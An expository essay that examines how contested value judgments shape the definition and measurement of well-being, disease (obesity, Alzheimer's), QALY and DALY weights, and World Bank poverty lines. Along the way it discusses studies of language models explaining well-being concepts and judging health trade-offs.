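None of these researchers set out to measure flourishing, though Killingsworth came close when he asked people how much they felt in control of their lives. He wanted to know why richer people feel better, and found that a sense of control accounted for 74 percent of the association between income and feelings. He treated control as a possible cause of well-being, but a psychologist who understands well-being as flourishing might count control as part of it, like competence. Holding control constant would then remove some of the benefit she wanted to measure. Adjusting for household income in a study of unemployment raises the same problem.

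### Findings that a definition rules out

Some definitions of well-being prevent researchers from ever finding certain people well off, such as Alexandrova's constant complainer and tortured artist. Suppose the complainer has close friends, interesting work and mostly pleasant days, but rates his life 3 out of 10 because he rates everything 3 out of 10. A researcher who defines well-being as life satisfaction has to record that the complainer is doing badly, and one who counts only feelings has to record the same of the artist.

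Defining well-being as flourishing excludes different people, such as a cheerful idler who is satisfied with his life but has achieved nothing. Alexandrova also imagines a follower of Aristotle who thinks only virtuous people can live well, so she includes a test of morality in her measure. If she studies a community of sociopaths, she will find that their well-being is low. That finding depends partly on how the sociopaths behave, but her definition already ensured that no sociopath could score well.

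Defining well-being as preference satisfaction nearly settles whether more income makes people better off. Suppose a woman receives an extra $10,000 a year and nothing else about her life changes. She can buy everything she bought before and more. If being better off means getting more of what she would choose, the money cannot make her worse off, and it makes her better off unless she wants nothing more that money can buy. An economist could conclude this without a survey. But if he counts only "clean" preferences, excluding ill-informed or compulsive ones, the definition no longer settles the question.

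Researchers can ignore such cases when they study averages. A few complainers spread evenly across incomes would hardly affect the relation between income and life satisfaction. They would affect it if complaining were more common among the rich or the poor, and a comparison of two countries could mislead if one had a culture of complaint.

The yes-or-no questions in the Gallup survey also ruled out a finding, since they could not show that some happy people are happier than others. Kahneman and Deaton wanted to measure emotional well-being, so missing part of it was a fault by their own standard, and better questions could correct it. But if well-being is defined as life satisfaction, no better questionnaire will show that the complainer is thriving. A researcher could reach that conclusion only by changing her mind about what well-being is.

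Alexandrova uses these cases to argue against impartiality, a common standard of objectivity under which moral and political values must play no part in deciding whether to accept a hypothesis. Mixed claims can't meet this standard, since the value judgment in the definition has already excluded some results. She thinks a weaker version is more sensible, in which values should play no further part once researchers have settled their measures, their methods and how much evidence they require. The income studies seem to meet this weaker standard. Their definition of emotional well-being left open whether there was a plateau, and Kahneman co-authored a paper showing that his own famous finding held only for a minority.

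### Whether context settles the meaning

On one view, "well-being" means different things in different settings, so there is no general question to answer. Alexandrova defends a version of this view, which she calls contextualism. Besser describes her main example in *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being*, a review of Alexandrova's 2017 book of the same name. Masha, who is pregnant, slips on an icy pavement. A passer-by who asks how she is wants to know whether she is hurt. A close friend who asks at a dinner party wants to hear how her whole life is going, including her insecure job. A social worker wants to know whether she can provide for her child. Alexandrova concludes that each of them has a different standard of well-being in mind, and that no general theory explains all three.

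Hawkins (2019), in *Diversity of Meaning and the Value of a Concept*, doubts that the passer-by is asking about well-being at all. The exchange uses expressions like "okay" and "How are you doing?", which English speakers use for many different standards. Strangers owe each other little more than help in avoiding serious harm. When Masha replies that she is okay, she tells him that he has done his part and may leave, and he learns almost nothing about how her life is going.

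Hawkins's other objections don't depend on this example. She grants that different groups use "well-being" differently, and she doesn't accuse scientists of misusing it. But she thinks the variety is a reason to separate the concepts more clearly, and she doubts that context reliably shows which one a speaker means. Suppose social workers say that an expectant mother has well-being if she has enough money and people to support her. They probably adopted this shorthand because mothers without these things tend to fare badly. If they forget that it is shorthand, they may come to think that well-being consists of money and support. They need a concept of how a mother's life is going all things considered to notice that she has both but is miserable, and that their standard doesn't reflect this.

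Alexandrova has a partial answer, because the friend at the dinner party uses this all-things-considered concept, so contextualism doesn't have to abolish it. But the friend's concept is then only one among several, and Hawkins wants it to be the standard by which people criticise the others. Besser has a related worry. Alexandrova argues that hedonism is unsuitable as an account of children's well-being but says this is no criticism of hedonism as a general theory, and Besser finds it hard to see why not.

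For research findings, Hawkins seems right that context is unreliable. Kahneman and Deaton distinguished emotional well-being from life evaluation, so a reader of their paper can tell which they mean, but someone who only hears that well-being stops rising at $75,000 can't. An AI analyst given a one-line question has even less context than the passer-by, who could see the ice.

### What studies of language models have built in

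To choose sensibly between conceptions of well-being, a language model would first have to know what the options are. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Are Today's LLMs Ready to Explain Well-Being Concepts?* They had ten models explain 2,194 concepts related to well-being, once for the general public and once for experts. Two other models graded the explanations, and the researchers checked a sample of the grades against human judgments. The ten models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are out of date.

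The researchers made the value-laden choices before prompting any model. They sorted the concepts into mental, physical and social well-being, and nearly half were physical. This division resembles the World Health Organization's 1946 definition of health as complete physical, mental and social well-being, and differs from psychologists' division into feelings, life satisfaction and flourishing. Each prompt named the concept to explain, so no model had to select the components of well-being.

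The grading also assumed that each concept has a correct definition. The graders scored accuracy by comparing each explanation with definitions from Wikipedia and a dictionary. That works well for a term like "blood pressure", but for a contested concept, a model that described the dispute might match the dictionary less closely than one that repeated a single definition. When the models wrote for experts, accuracy fell from 4.72 to 3.41 out of 5 for DeepSeek-V3 and from 4.73 to 3.72 for OpenAI's o4-mini. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models made more factual errors. Some of the drop could also come from explanations that rightly went beyond the dictionary, but the scores don't show how much. The graders did give credit for mentioning limitations and controversies, but only in explanations for experts.

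In a further experiment, Jiang and colleagues trained a small model to write better explanations, using larger models' explanations as good examples and smaller models' as bad ones. The small model's average score for the general public rose from 2.74 to as much as 3.25. If the larger models tended to present well-being as life satisfaction, for example, this training could pass on the habit without anyone deciding it was right. The researchers did not test for this, but it would be a machine version of Alexandrova's implicit route.

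A model could accurately describe every conception in this section and still use the life-satisfaction column whenever it analysed a survey. Asking it to predict how satisfied people in various countries are with their lives wouldn't reveal this preference either, because the question's writer has already chosen life satisfaction. A direct test would give an agent the Gallup file, ask whether more income raises well-being, and record which columns it used. An agent that used the ladder would report that well-being keeps rising with income, and one that used the questions about feelings would report that it stops rising at about $75,000.

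## Drawing thresholds and setting weights: disease and health

Researchers who agree about what health consists of still have to set a threshold for how far someone must fall short of it to count as ill. If they want to compare illnesses, they also have to decide how bad each one is and weight it accordingly. Governments and insurers use these thresholds and weights to decide whom to treat and what to pay for.

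### What makes a condition a disease

The modern debate about how to define disease goes back, as *Health and disease between naturalism and normativism* recounts, to the 1970s, when the philosopher Christopher Boorse tried to do it without any value judgment. His biostatistical theory works in three steps:

1. Take a reference class, which is everyone of the same species, sex and age group.
2. Work out what each organ or process typically contributes to survival and reproduction in that class. This is its normal function.
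3. Count someone as diseased if one of her parts performs its function less efficiently than is typical.

On this account, a woman of 40 whose heart pumps much less blood than other women's hearts has a disease, even if she never notices. But Boorse agrees that people need values to judge whether the disease is bad for her and whether anyone should treat it.

Critics argue that choosing a reference class and a cut-off brings values back in. Thin bones are typical of women at 80 but far from typical at 30. Somebody has to justify grouping people by age and not by, say, how much they drink, since a scarred liver may be typical of heavy drinkers. *The concept of health and disease* (1998) also uses evolutionary theory to reject the idea of species-typical functioning.

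Boorse replies that he is describing how pathologists already classify people. They compare people who share a functional design, and heavy drinkers don't have a separate one. But he concedes that the distance below average at which functioning becomes abnormal can only be a convention. This concession matters a great deal for diagnostic manuals, which have to set such thresholds. As with Nagel's anemic animals, the obvious reason to set the threshold at a particular bone density is the harm that occurs below it, here how often women break their hips.

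Jerome Wakefield, who writes mainly about mental disorder, proposed in 1992 that a disorder is a harmful dysfunction. Some mechanism in the body or mind must fail to do what natural selection shaped it to do, and the failure must harm the person by the standards of her culture. He intends the first condition to be factual and the second to be evaluative. On this account, ordinary grief hurts but isn't a disorder, because no mechanism has failed. A harmless dysfunction isn't a disorder either.

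One difficulty is that people need abilities too recent for natural selection to have shaped. Severe dyslexia harms a child in a literate society, but no part of the brain evolved for reading. Wakefield answers that dyslexia is a disorder if some older mechanism has failed, perhaps one that processes speech, and that a child who can't read because nobody taught him has no disorder. This distinguishes the two children correctly, but a diagnosis may then depend on a guess about evolution that nobody can check.

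Normativists hold that disease is an evaluative concept, so calling a condition a disease always implies that it is bad. They can point to the American Psychiatric Association's 1973 vote to stop classifying homosexuality as a disorder. On their view, the vote mainly reflected a changed judgment about whether there was anything wrong with being gay. The usual objection is that misfortune, ugliness and vice are also bad, but nobody treats them as diseases. Some normativists reply by adding criteria. Rachel Cooper requires that the condition be bad for the person, that the person be unlucky to have it, and that medicine could in principle treat it.

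The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of Disease and Health* says that recent philosophers tend to combine empirical judgments about physiology with normative judgments about behaviour or well-being. Pain is hard to classify without both. The encyclopedia entry *Health and Disease* points out that people treat migraine as abnormal and teething as normal, though both hurt. It is an empirical fact that teething is part of typical development, but a parent can give a baby something for the pain without calling it a disease. The label matters more when a doctor or insurer won't act without one.

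### Obesity with and without illness

Doctors have usually diagnosed obesity from the body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. The standard cut-off is 30, or 27.5 for Asian people. *Defining disease or delaying care* (2026) notes that BMI overstates health risks for muscular people and understates them for people with a lot of fat around their organs.

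In *Definition and diagnostic criteria of clinical obesity* (Rubino, Cummings and colleagues, 2025), a commission of 58 experts convened by a Lancet journal proposed a two-step replacement. A doctor first confirms that the patient has excess fat, by measuring it directly or by combining BMI with waist measurements. High readings on two of waist circumference, waist-to-hip ratio and waist-to-height ratio are enough whatever the BMI, and a BMI above 40 is enough on its own. The doctor then checks whether the fat has impaired an organ or made daily activities such as walking, bathing or dressing substantially harder than is normal for the patient's age. If it has, the patient has "clinical obesity", which is an illness. Otherwise the patient has "preclinical obesity", which the commission regards as a state of health with a raised risk.

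The commission lists 18 signs of clinical obesity in adults, some easier to meet than others. Raised blood pressure is enough by itself for a diagnosis, but high blood sugar counts only alongside high triglycerides and low HDL cholesterol. Someone with obesity who has only one of those three metabolic problems, and no other sign, is classed as having preclinical obesity.

The commissioners say they wanted objective criteria, and they describe clinical obesity in terms close to Boorse's, as a substantial deviation from normal bodily functioning. But they grant that risk can rise continuously with fat, and that they divide health from illness "for clinical and policy-related purposes". They thought that calling all obesity a disease would carry an "unacceptably high risk of overdiagnosis", with needless drugs and operations at great cost. They also objected to insurers who refuse treatment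 unless the patient has a second disease, because some people are already ill from obesity alone. These are reasons about whom it is right to treat. Once the criteria are set, a doctor can apply them without sharing those reasons, just as anyone can apply the vet's threshold for anemia.

At least 90 percent of the commissioners agreed with every statement they adopted. That is impressive, though the organisers chose the commissioners, and the process was designed to reword statements until more people could accept them.

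Fourman, Awwad and colleagues (2025), in *Implications of a New Obesity Definition Among the All of Us Cohort*, applied the new definition to 301,026 American adults. The share classified as obese rose from 42.9 percent by BMI to 68.6 percent. The new definition added 78,047 people because of their waist measurements and removed only 678. Clinical obesity, which the definition counts as illness, affected 36.1 percent. A newspaper could therefore use the same data to report that the new definition raises the obesity rate by more than half, or that it classifies fewer people as ill from obesity than BMI classified as obese.

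The commission's definition also changes who counts as a patient. A man with a BMI of 34, a large waist and no organ trouble is obese by BMI and can get weight-loss drugs, but under the commission's definition he is preclinical and would usually get counselling and monitoring. A woman with a BMI of 24, fat concentrated around her waist and high blood pressure isn't obese by BMI, but under the commission's definition she has clinical obesity and should get treatment. Fourman and colleagues counted such cases, leaving out people with diabetes who could get the newer weight-loss drugs anyway. Of those who qualified for drugs under the present rules, 51.2 percent didn't have clinical obesity, and 22.2 percent of those with clinical obesity didn't qualify.

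Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence of Clinical Obesity in US Adults*, did a similar recount in a nationally representative survey of 4,990 people. Almost the same number of adults met each definition, but only 25.8 percent met both.

| Group | Obese by BMI (%) | Clinical obesity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| Aged 20 to 29 | 37.9 | 14.1 |
| Aged 80 or over | 31.4 | 83.7 |
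| Lowest income quarter | 42.9 | 53.2 |
| Highest income quarter | 41.9 | 39.8 |

"Poorer Americans have more obesity" is a mixed claim, and this table supports it only for clinical obesity. The gap between the poorest and richest quarters is one percentage point by BMI, well within the margin of error, and about 13 points by the commission's definition of clinical obesity. The figures aren't adjusted for age, so part of the larger gap may be due to older people having lower incomes. An AI analyst that received the survey file would find BMI already calculated in one column but would have to derive clinical obesity from many. It would therefore have a practical reason to use BMI, which would lead it to report that income makes no difference.

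The age figures raise a problem for Boorse's theory. Over half of the people aged 70 or more in Fourman and colleagues' data had clinical obesity. If disease means functioning worse than is typical for one's age, some of them may not count as diseased, because their age group as a whole functions badly. The commission adjusts for age when it assesses daily activities, but the wording of several of its organ criteria includes no such adjustment. One can defend counting a 75-year-old's high blood pressure as an illness because it harms her, however common it is, but this defense is closer to Wakefield's second condition than to anything in Boorse. *The new definition of obesity applies to 75% of U.S. adults* (2026), a summary by epocrates, reports that in another recount nearly every adult over 50 had obesity, and that the researchers suggested age-specific criteria.

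Critics of the split between clinical and preclinical obesity worry mostly about the people classed as preclinical. One concern in *Unpacking adiposity* (Mancini, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) is that treatment for these people, especially children, may be delayed. Fourman and colleagues' follow-up gives the critics some support. Compared with people who had neither obesity nor organ trouble, people with preclinical obesity were 3.3 times as likely to develop diabetes at any given time and 1.4 times as likely to have a heart attack, stroke or acute heart failure. Their risk of death was not clearly higher, but the median follow-up was only four years. Among people who accept all of these numbers, those who think medicine should prevent harm will want the line drawn earlier than those who worry more about medicating people who feel fine.

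Applying the definition requires further choices. The commission requires that the fat caused the organ trouble, but Fourman and colleagues couldn't establish this, so they counted everyone who had both. They point out that doctors might infer the cause if the organ recovered after treatment, but would need the diagnosis first to justify the treatment. ConscienHealth's *Crunching Numbers on the Definition of Clinical Obesity* (2025) quotes an estimate by Yao and colleagues that about a quarter of people could move between clinical and preclinical obesity, depending on how metabolic disorders and physical impairments are defined. *The new definition of obesity* compared four ways of confirming excess fat in Peru and found that the share of adults with clinical obesity ranged from a sixth to nearly a quarter, depending on the method.

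In *Prevalence of pre-clinical and clinical obesity in adults*, an analysis of surveys from 56 countries, clinical obesity required a BMI of at least 30, so the woman with a BMI of 24 could never have it. But cholesterol of 200 mg/dl was enough to count as metabolic trouble, a much more lenient requirement than the commission's, which was a cluster of three problems. *Operational Approach to the Lancet 2025 Obesity Framework in Mexican Adults*, like the commission, accepted waist measurements alone, and found that 23.2 percent of Mexicans with clinical obesity had a BMI below 30. All of these researchers say they are measuring "clinical obesity", so an agent that put their figures in one table would be comparing different things under one name.

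### Alzheimer's disease with and without symptoms

Doctors used to diagnose Alzheimer's disease from symptoms such as memory loss. According to the history in *Perspectives from Alzheimer's Disease Research Centers site directors*, the 1984 criteria were clinical, and in 2018 a group proposed defining the disease by deposits of two proteins, amyloid and tau, in the brain. In 2024 an Alzheimer's Association work group went further. Its principles, as Jack (2025) states them in *Revised Criteria for Diagnosis and Staging of Alzheimer's Disease*, are that the disease is biological, that it is first evident when the brain changes appear, before any symptoms, and that a positive result on certain "Core 1" tests is enough to diagnose it. According to *Exosomal Non-Coding RNAs as Potential Biomarkers for Alzheimer's Disease*, these tests include amyloid brain scans, tests of spinal fluid and, if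 accurate enough, a blood test.

*Alzheimer Disease as a Clinical-Biological Construct* (Dubois, Villain and colleagues, 2024) is the reply from the International Working Group, a rival body of 46 experts from 17 countries. The group would diagnose Alzheimer's only in people who have both the biomarkers and either mild cognitive impairment or dementia. Most people with the biomarkers and normal cognition would count as "at risk", with exceptions such as carriers of rare mutations who are almost certain to develop dementia.

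A woman of 68 who has a positive amyloid scan and an excellent memory has Alzheimer's disease according to the Association but not according to the Working Group. If a town has 100 people with both biomarkers and symptoms and another 200 with biomarkers alone, it has 300 people with Alzheimer's under the Association's definition and 100 under the Working Group's. The choice of definition can also change findings about causes. If exercise delayed memory loss until after most people had died of something else, but had no effect on amyloid, then "exercise prevents Alzheimer's disease" would be true under the Working Group's definition and false under the Association's.

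The Working Group's case rests partly on facts. *From clinical judgment to biology* notes that not everyone with positive biomarkers develops symptoms and that results vary with the marker and the laboratory. Better tests could remove that variation and predict more accurately who will decline, but they could not show how high a chance of dementia makes a healthy person ill today. That depends on how a diagnosis affects someone, including how she plans her remaining years and how other people treat her. Dubois told MDedge that clinicians should be "very careful" about using the word with people who have no impairment.

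The Association's side can answer that doctors often diagnose diseases before patients feel them. A small tumour is cancer when a scan finds it, even if the patient would have died of old age before noticing it. Jack also mentions that regulators have approved treatments aimed at the underlying pathology, which makes an early diagnosis more useful than it was. And *Alzheimer's disease*, a review, reports that the work group says its criteria "are not intended to be specific clinical practice guidelines". On that reading, researchers could use the biological definition while doctors told patients something else. This seems reasonable as long as the research meaning of the word stays within research, but a news story that combines one group's prevalence figure with the other's description of the disease will mislead people badly.

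The two sides roughly match the positions of Boorse and Wakefield. A Boorsian can call the woman of 68 diseased if some process in her brain works less well than is normal for her age, while Wakefield would say that she has no disorder until this harms her. Neither theory settles the dispute, because the two sides disagree about which of these meanings doctors should give to "disease".

### Years of life and their weights

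Once researchers have settled who is ill, they may want to know which illness does the most damage. One of the two main units they use is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is a year of life multiplied by a value for the person's health, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. Ten years at 0.7 make 7 QALYs. Health economists compare treatments by how many QALYs each adds for its cost.

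A disability-adjusted life year (DALY) measures loss. For any disease,

DALYs = years of life lost + (years lived with disability × disability weight).

The disability weight runs the other way, from 0 for full health to 1 for a state equivalent to death. The Global Burden of Disease study uses disability weights to estimate health losses from hundreds of diseases and injuries worldwide.

The values for QALYs usually come from surveys of the general public. In a time trade-off, an interviewer describes a health state and asks how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in that state. Someone who answers seven has valued it at 0.7. Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Valuing health‐related quality of life*, combined this with a simpler task, choosing the better of two states. They interviewed 996 people in England to value the 3,125 possible states in the EQ-5D-5L, a questionnaire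 with five levels of severity for each of mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. Problems with pain and with anxiety or depression got the most weight.

Some people say they would rather be dead than live in certain states, so values can fall below zero. The public rated over a third of states as worse than dead in the older English values, which were for a three-level version of the questionnaire, but only 5.1 percent in the new set. Prolonging life in a state with a negative value reduces total QALYs, so the revision could change the effect of some treatments from a loss to a gain. *The EQ-5D-5L valuation study in Nigeria* reports a value of −0.733 for the worst state. An analyst who converts questionnaire answers into QALYs must pick one country's values, and in code this choice may be a single function argument.

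The lowest values also depend on how the interview works. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare* (2025) points out that the standard protocol lets people say that a state is moderately worse than death, but not that it is much worse. Suppose five people value a state at 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, −0.5 and −1, where −1 is the lowest value the protocol allows. The average is 0. If the last person would have answered −4 without that limit, the average would be −0.6. The median is 0.4 in both cases, so using medians would avoid the problem, but then it would make no difference how far below death that person places the state.

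The Global Burden of Disease study changed how it sets disability weights. In the 1990s it asked health professionals to make trade-offs between groups of people, for instance by choosing between prolonging the lives of healthy people and prolonging those of a larger number of disabled people. For its 2010 edition it surveyed the public in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and also online. Respondents read short descriptions of two people and said which one was healthier. The researchers could use these answers to rank the health states and estimate how far apart they are, but not to place them relative to death. To do that, they used population health equivalence questions, which asked how many cases of a lasting illness a programme would have to prevent to do as much good as one that prevents 1,000 deaths. An answer of 5,000 implies a weight of 1,000/5,000, or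 0.2.

The new weights differed a lot for some conditions. The weight for blindness fell from about 0.6 to about 0.2, so 20 years of blindness counted as 4 lost years instead of 12. This may be partly because people consider a blind person quite healthy, even if they would hate to lose their own sight. Asking who is healthier is different from asking whose life you would rather have, and choosing between these questions is a value judgment about what the weights should measure. *Eliciting national and subnational sets of disability weights in mainland China* (2022) describes a study that used the same two kinds of question for 206 health states but put them to health workers, which again raises the question of whose answers should count.

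### When the years fall

Analysts also have to decide whether a year of health lost far in the future matters as much as one lost now. Suppose one person dies at 20 and loses 60 years, while seven people each live for 20 years with a condition of weight 0.3. If every year counts equally, the death accounts for 60 DALYs and the illness for 7 × 20 × 0.3 = 42.

The Global Burden of Disease study originally discounted future years at 3 percent. With continuous discounting at a rate *r*, a loss that lasts *L* years counts as

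(1 − e^(−*rL*)) / *r* years.

This gives (1 − e^(−1.8)) / 0.03, or 27.8, for the death. Twenty years become 15.04 after discounting, so the total for the illness is 7 × 0.3 × 15.04 = 31.6. The illness is now the bigger problem, because more of the years lost to the early death lie far in the future. The ranking reverses at a discount rate of about 2.1 percent.

The study's original method also weighted years by age. A year at age *a* counted as 0.1658 × *a* × e^(−0.04*a*), or about 1.5 at age 25 and 0.5 at age 80. Its designers argued that other people depend most on young and middle-aged adults. If the seven people also fall ill at 20, the four possible combinations are as follows.

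| How years count | One death at 20 | Seven people ill for 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| All equally | 60.0 | 42.0 |
| Age weights only | 66.1 | 61.8 |
| 3% discounting only | 27.8 | 31.6 |
| Both | 35.0 | 46.7 |

The study dropped discounting and age weights in its 2010 edition, published in 2012, after its leaders consulted philosophers, ethicists and economists. Critics had long complained that the age weights made children and old people count for less. The study's leaders wanted the DALY to measure how much health people had lost. A year of illness is the same loss of health whether the person is 25 or 70, and whether it happens next year or in 2050. How much a society should care about the person's age or the timing is a separate question.

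This made the measure easier to understand, but not value-free. The 60 years lost still depend on a standard for how long people ought to live. The original study used a life expectancy at birth of 80 for men and 82.5 for women, and the 2010 edition used 86 for both. Readers will also assume that the disease with the most DALYs matters most, and on that reading, counting all years equally implies that age and timing don't matter.

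There are also good arguments for discounting future health when deciding how to spend money. If planners discount costs but not health, they can always do better by waiting another year, because the money grows and the lives saved count the same, so they could wait forever. Many cost-effectiveness analyses therefore still discount health, so a report on "DALYs averted" and a report on the "burden" of the same disease may count future years differently.

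### The objection from disabled people

Disabled people have objected to QALYs for decades. Suppose two people of 40 need an operation that will give each of them 20 more years. One is otherwise in full health, and the other has a lasting disability that the public values at 0.7. The operation produces 20 QALYs for the first and 14 for the second. An insurer that pays up to $50,000 per QALY would spend up to $1,000,000 on the first and up to $700,000 on the second, although both would die without it. The philosopher John Harris called this double jeopardy, because someone who already has the bad luck to be disabled then gets less help to stay alive.

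A second complaint is about who sets the values. People who live with a disability often rate their lives higher than outsiders expect. But bodies such as NICE, which advises the English health service on what to pay for, prefer the public's values to patients' own, as *The Relative Impacts of Disease on Health Status and Capability Wellbeing* notes. Some people defend using the public's values as more objective across diseases.

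Defenders of QALYs reply that the numbers rate health states, not the worth of people. They add that disabled people would lose if their health state were given a value of 1, because a cure would then produce no QALYs and nobody would have a reason to pay for it. Both points are right, but neither changes the calculation, and a person who gets 14 QALYs instead of 20 gains little from being told that the numbers don't rate her worth.

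A partial repair is to count every year of life a treatment adds as a full year, whoever receives it, and use the quality values only for improvements in health. Some American assessments report results this way alongside ordinary QALYs. The operation then counts as 20 full years for each person, and curing the disability still has value. The DALY already does this in part, since the burden study counts 60 lost years for a death at age 20 whether or not the person was disabled.

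The objection about who sets the values is harder to answer. Suppose patients value a health state at 0.9 and the public values it at 0.7. The patients know what the state is like, but they may have lowered their expectations. The public pays for the service but is partly guessing what the state is like. An analyst who uses the public's number without comment may be imposing a value judgment in Alexandrova's sense, since people living in that state have good reason to reject it.

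### Language models as judges of health

Researchers have started asking language models to make such judgments. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans pairs of life stories that differed in features such as income, longevity and working conditions. They asked both the model and the people to choose the life they would prefer for themselves. The researchers treat the model's choices as possible evidence about human preferences, and report that these choices help predict what an individual will choose.

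An earlier study, *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices*, tested the older GPT-4 on choices between cancer treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, limits on health and cost to the patient. It used 50 synthetic patients, built from real patients' answers, with 48 choices each. In both studies, people chose in advance which features of a life or a treatment to vary. The models had to trade these features off, which is close to setting a weight, but they didn't have to define health.

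Other studies look at who should get scarce care. *Who Gets the Kidney* (2025) compares models' decisions about kidney patients with human judgments, and *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) examines whether models show the same disagreement and indecision as people or converge on strategies of their own. Convergence would matter even if each answer were defensible. Doctors who disagree about whether age should count will make somewhat different decisions, but a single model used in a hundred hospitals could apply the same contested view in all of them.

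None of these four studies tested how models choose a definition. The researchers never asked a model to count people with obesity or Alzheimer's without telling it which criteria to use, or to compare two diseases without telling it whether to discount. Researchers who test models on diagnosis or disability rating usually grade the answers against an official standard, which also settles the definition beforehand.

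A model that predicts the public's preferences well could be used to supply the weights, but even a perfect one would reproduce the public's guesses about disability. Correctly predicting that most people would value a wheelchair user's health at 0.7 doesn't make 0.7 the right weight. A wheelchair user could make the same objection to the model that she makes to the survey.

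## Setting a line and adding people up: poverty

The economist Amartya Sen pointed out in 1976 that measuring poverty requires both identification and aggregation. Identification means deciding who is poor, and is much like deciding who is ill. Aggregation means combining the situations of the poor into one figure for a town or a country. This involves weighting people's shortfalls from the poverty line, much as health economists weight states of health, so people who agree about who is poor can still disagree about which of two towns is poorer.

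### Who counts as poor

An absolute poverty line is the cost of a fixed standard of living, usually enough food plus an allowance for clothing, shelter and other needs. It rests on the value judgment that being poor means going without necessities, regardless of what other people have.

A relative poverty line moves with a society's incomes. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, counts people as at risk of poverty if they have less than 60 percent of their country's median income. The World Bank's *Replicability package for PRWP* (2025) uses the same line for countries with no other official figure. A relative line reflects the value judgment that people are poor if they can't take part in the ordinary life of their own society. Adam Smith made a similar point when he wrote that a labourer of his day would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, though the Greeks and Romans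 had lived comfortably without linen.

A multidimensional measure is based directly on what people lack. *June 2025 Update to the Multidimensional Poverty Measure* (Lara Ibarra, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the World Bank's version, which combines money, education and access to basic infrastructure. Someone who uses it holds that schooling and services such as clean water matter in themselves, so a family with enough money but no school within reach still lacks something important.

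Suppose a recession halves everybody's income. A poverty line set at 60 percent of the median income halves too, so relative poverty doesn't change, even if many families now go hungry. If instead middle incomes rise while poor people's incomes stay the same, relative poverty rises although nobody's income has fallen. "The recession increased poverty" is therefore a mixed claim, which may be true if the poverty line is absolute and false if it is relative.

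### From $2.15 to $3.00 a day

The World Bank's international poverty line is absolute, but the Bank doesn't work out the cost of necessities itself. It takes the standard from the governments of poor countries. Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) explains the method, which has three steps:

1. For each country, find the daily amount that reproduces the official national poverty rate in the Bank's own survey data. Ethiopia's official rate in 2015 was 23.5 percent, and 23.5 percent of Ethiopians consumed $2.59 a day or less, so Ethiopia's line is $2.59. (These are "international dollars", which adjust for price differences between countries.)
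2. Take the median of these lines among low-income countries.
3. Round it to the nearest ten cents.

In June 2025 the Bank did this with 23 countries and newer price data. The median was Burkina Faso's line of $3.04, so the international line rose from $2.15 to $3.00. According to the World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025), new prices alone would have raised it by about 35 cents, to $2.50. The other 50 cents came largely from higher national lines. Togo's, for example, rose from $2.17 to $3.51.

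The estimated number of people in extreme poverty in 2022 rose from 713 million to 838 million after a revision. In *Global Poverty Revisited Using 2021 PPPs and New Data on Consumption*, the paper behind the revision, Foster, Jolliffe and colleagues (2025) describe the increase as the net effect of new prices, a new poverty line and new household surveys. Our World in Data's figures for 2024 show that these changes partly offset each other.

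| Data and line | People in extreme poverty, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Old surveys and prices, $2.15 | 692 million |
| New surveys and prices, line raised only for US inflation ($2.38) | about 540 million |
| New surveys and prices, $3.00 | 817 million |

The new surveys and prices together removed about 150 million people from the poverty count, and raising the line beyond inflation added about 277 million. Most of that addition comes from the national lines, because changes in relative prices account for only 8 cents of the 62-cent increase from $2.38 to $3.00.

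India accounts for much of the effect of the new surveys. Its statisticians used to ask what a household consumed in the past 30 days, but now ask about perishable food over 7 days, and people report more. For 2011–12, when they asked both ways, the switch lowered the measured poverty rate from 22.9 to 16.2 percent at the old line. *India's Poverty Story Transformed* (2025), from the Indian government's Press Information Bureau, gives these figures. It also says that India's new data took 125 million people off the global count, while the new line would have added 226 million. That leaves a net increase of 101 million, so the remaining 24 million presumably came from new surveys elsewhere. The 226 million probably combines the effects of the new line and the new prices.

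What counts as a basic need is partly a value judgment, while how much rice a family ate last week and, more or less, what it cost are factual questions. But the World Bank's economists say that the new poverty lines "do not reflect rising ambitions". Better surveys, mostly in West Africa, found that households were spending more on things other than food than earlier surveys had recorded. National statistical offices base the non-food part of their poverty lines on what households actually spend, so that part rose too.

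So the Bank is right that its rule stayed the same, but the rule contains a judgment, roughly that what people already spend on other things shows what they need. Someone who thinks of the line as a fixed basket of goods would say that the standard rose by 26 percent after inflation, and that the surveys showed that poor families were better off than people had thought. The Bank also applies the new line to countries whose surveys haven't improved. A family there might live on more than $3.00 a day but be counted below the line because nobody asked about the meals it bought on the street.

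### How the line changes the story

The revision increased estimates of both extreme poverty and progress against it. It raised the extreme poverty rate by 6 percentage points for 1990 but by only 1.5 points for 2022, so the estimated number of people who escaped extreme poverty between those years rose from 1.3 billion to 1.5 billion.

The Bank also publishes two higher lines, based on the national lines of middle-income countries. The same update raised one from $3.65 to $4.20 and the other from $6.85 to $8.30. The estimated number of poor people in 2022 fell by 180 million at the $4.20 line, mainly because of the Indian survey, and rose by 258 million at the $8.30 line. A journalist could therefore write that the Bank had found more poverty or less, depending on which line she used.

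The latest estimate, in the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026), is that 811 million people, or one in ten, live on less than $3.00 a day in 2026. This is a "nowcast", meaning the Bank projected it from earlier data. In 1990 the figure was around 2.3 billion, so the number of people in extreme poverty has fallen by nearly two-thirds. But 3.7 billion people live on less than $8.30 a day, about as many as in 1990. Their share of the world's population has fallen because the population has grown a lot. So whether poverty at that level has improved depends on whether one cares about the number of poor people or the proportion.

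Even $8.30 a day would be a very low poverty line in a rich country. Britain's is equivalent to around $30 a day, and Our World in Data calculates that 80 percent of the world's people would be poor by that standard.

### One standard for everyone

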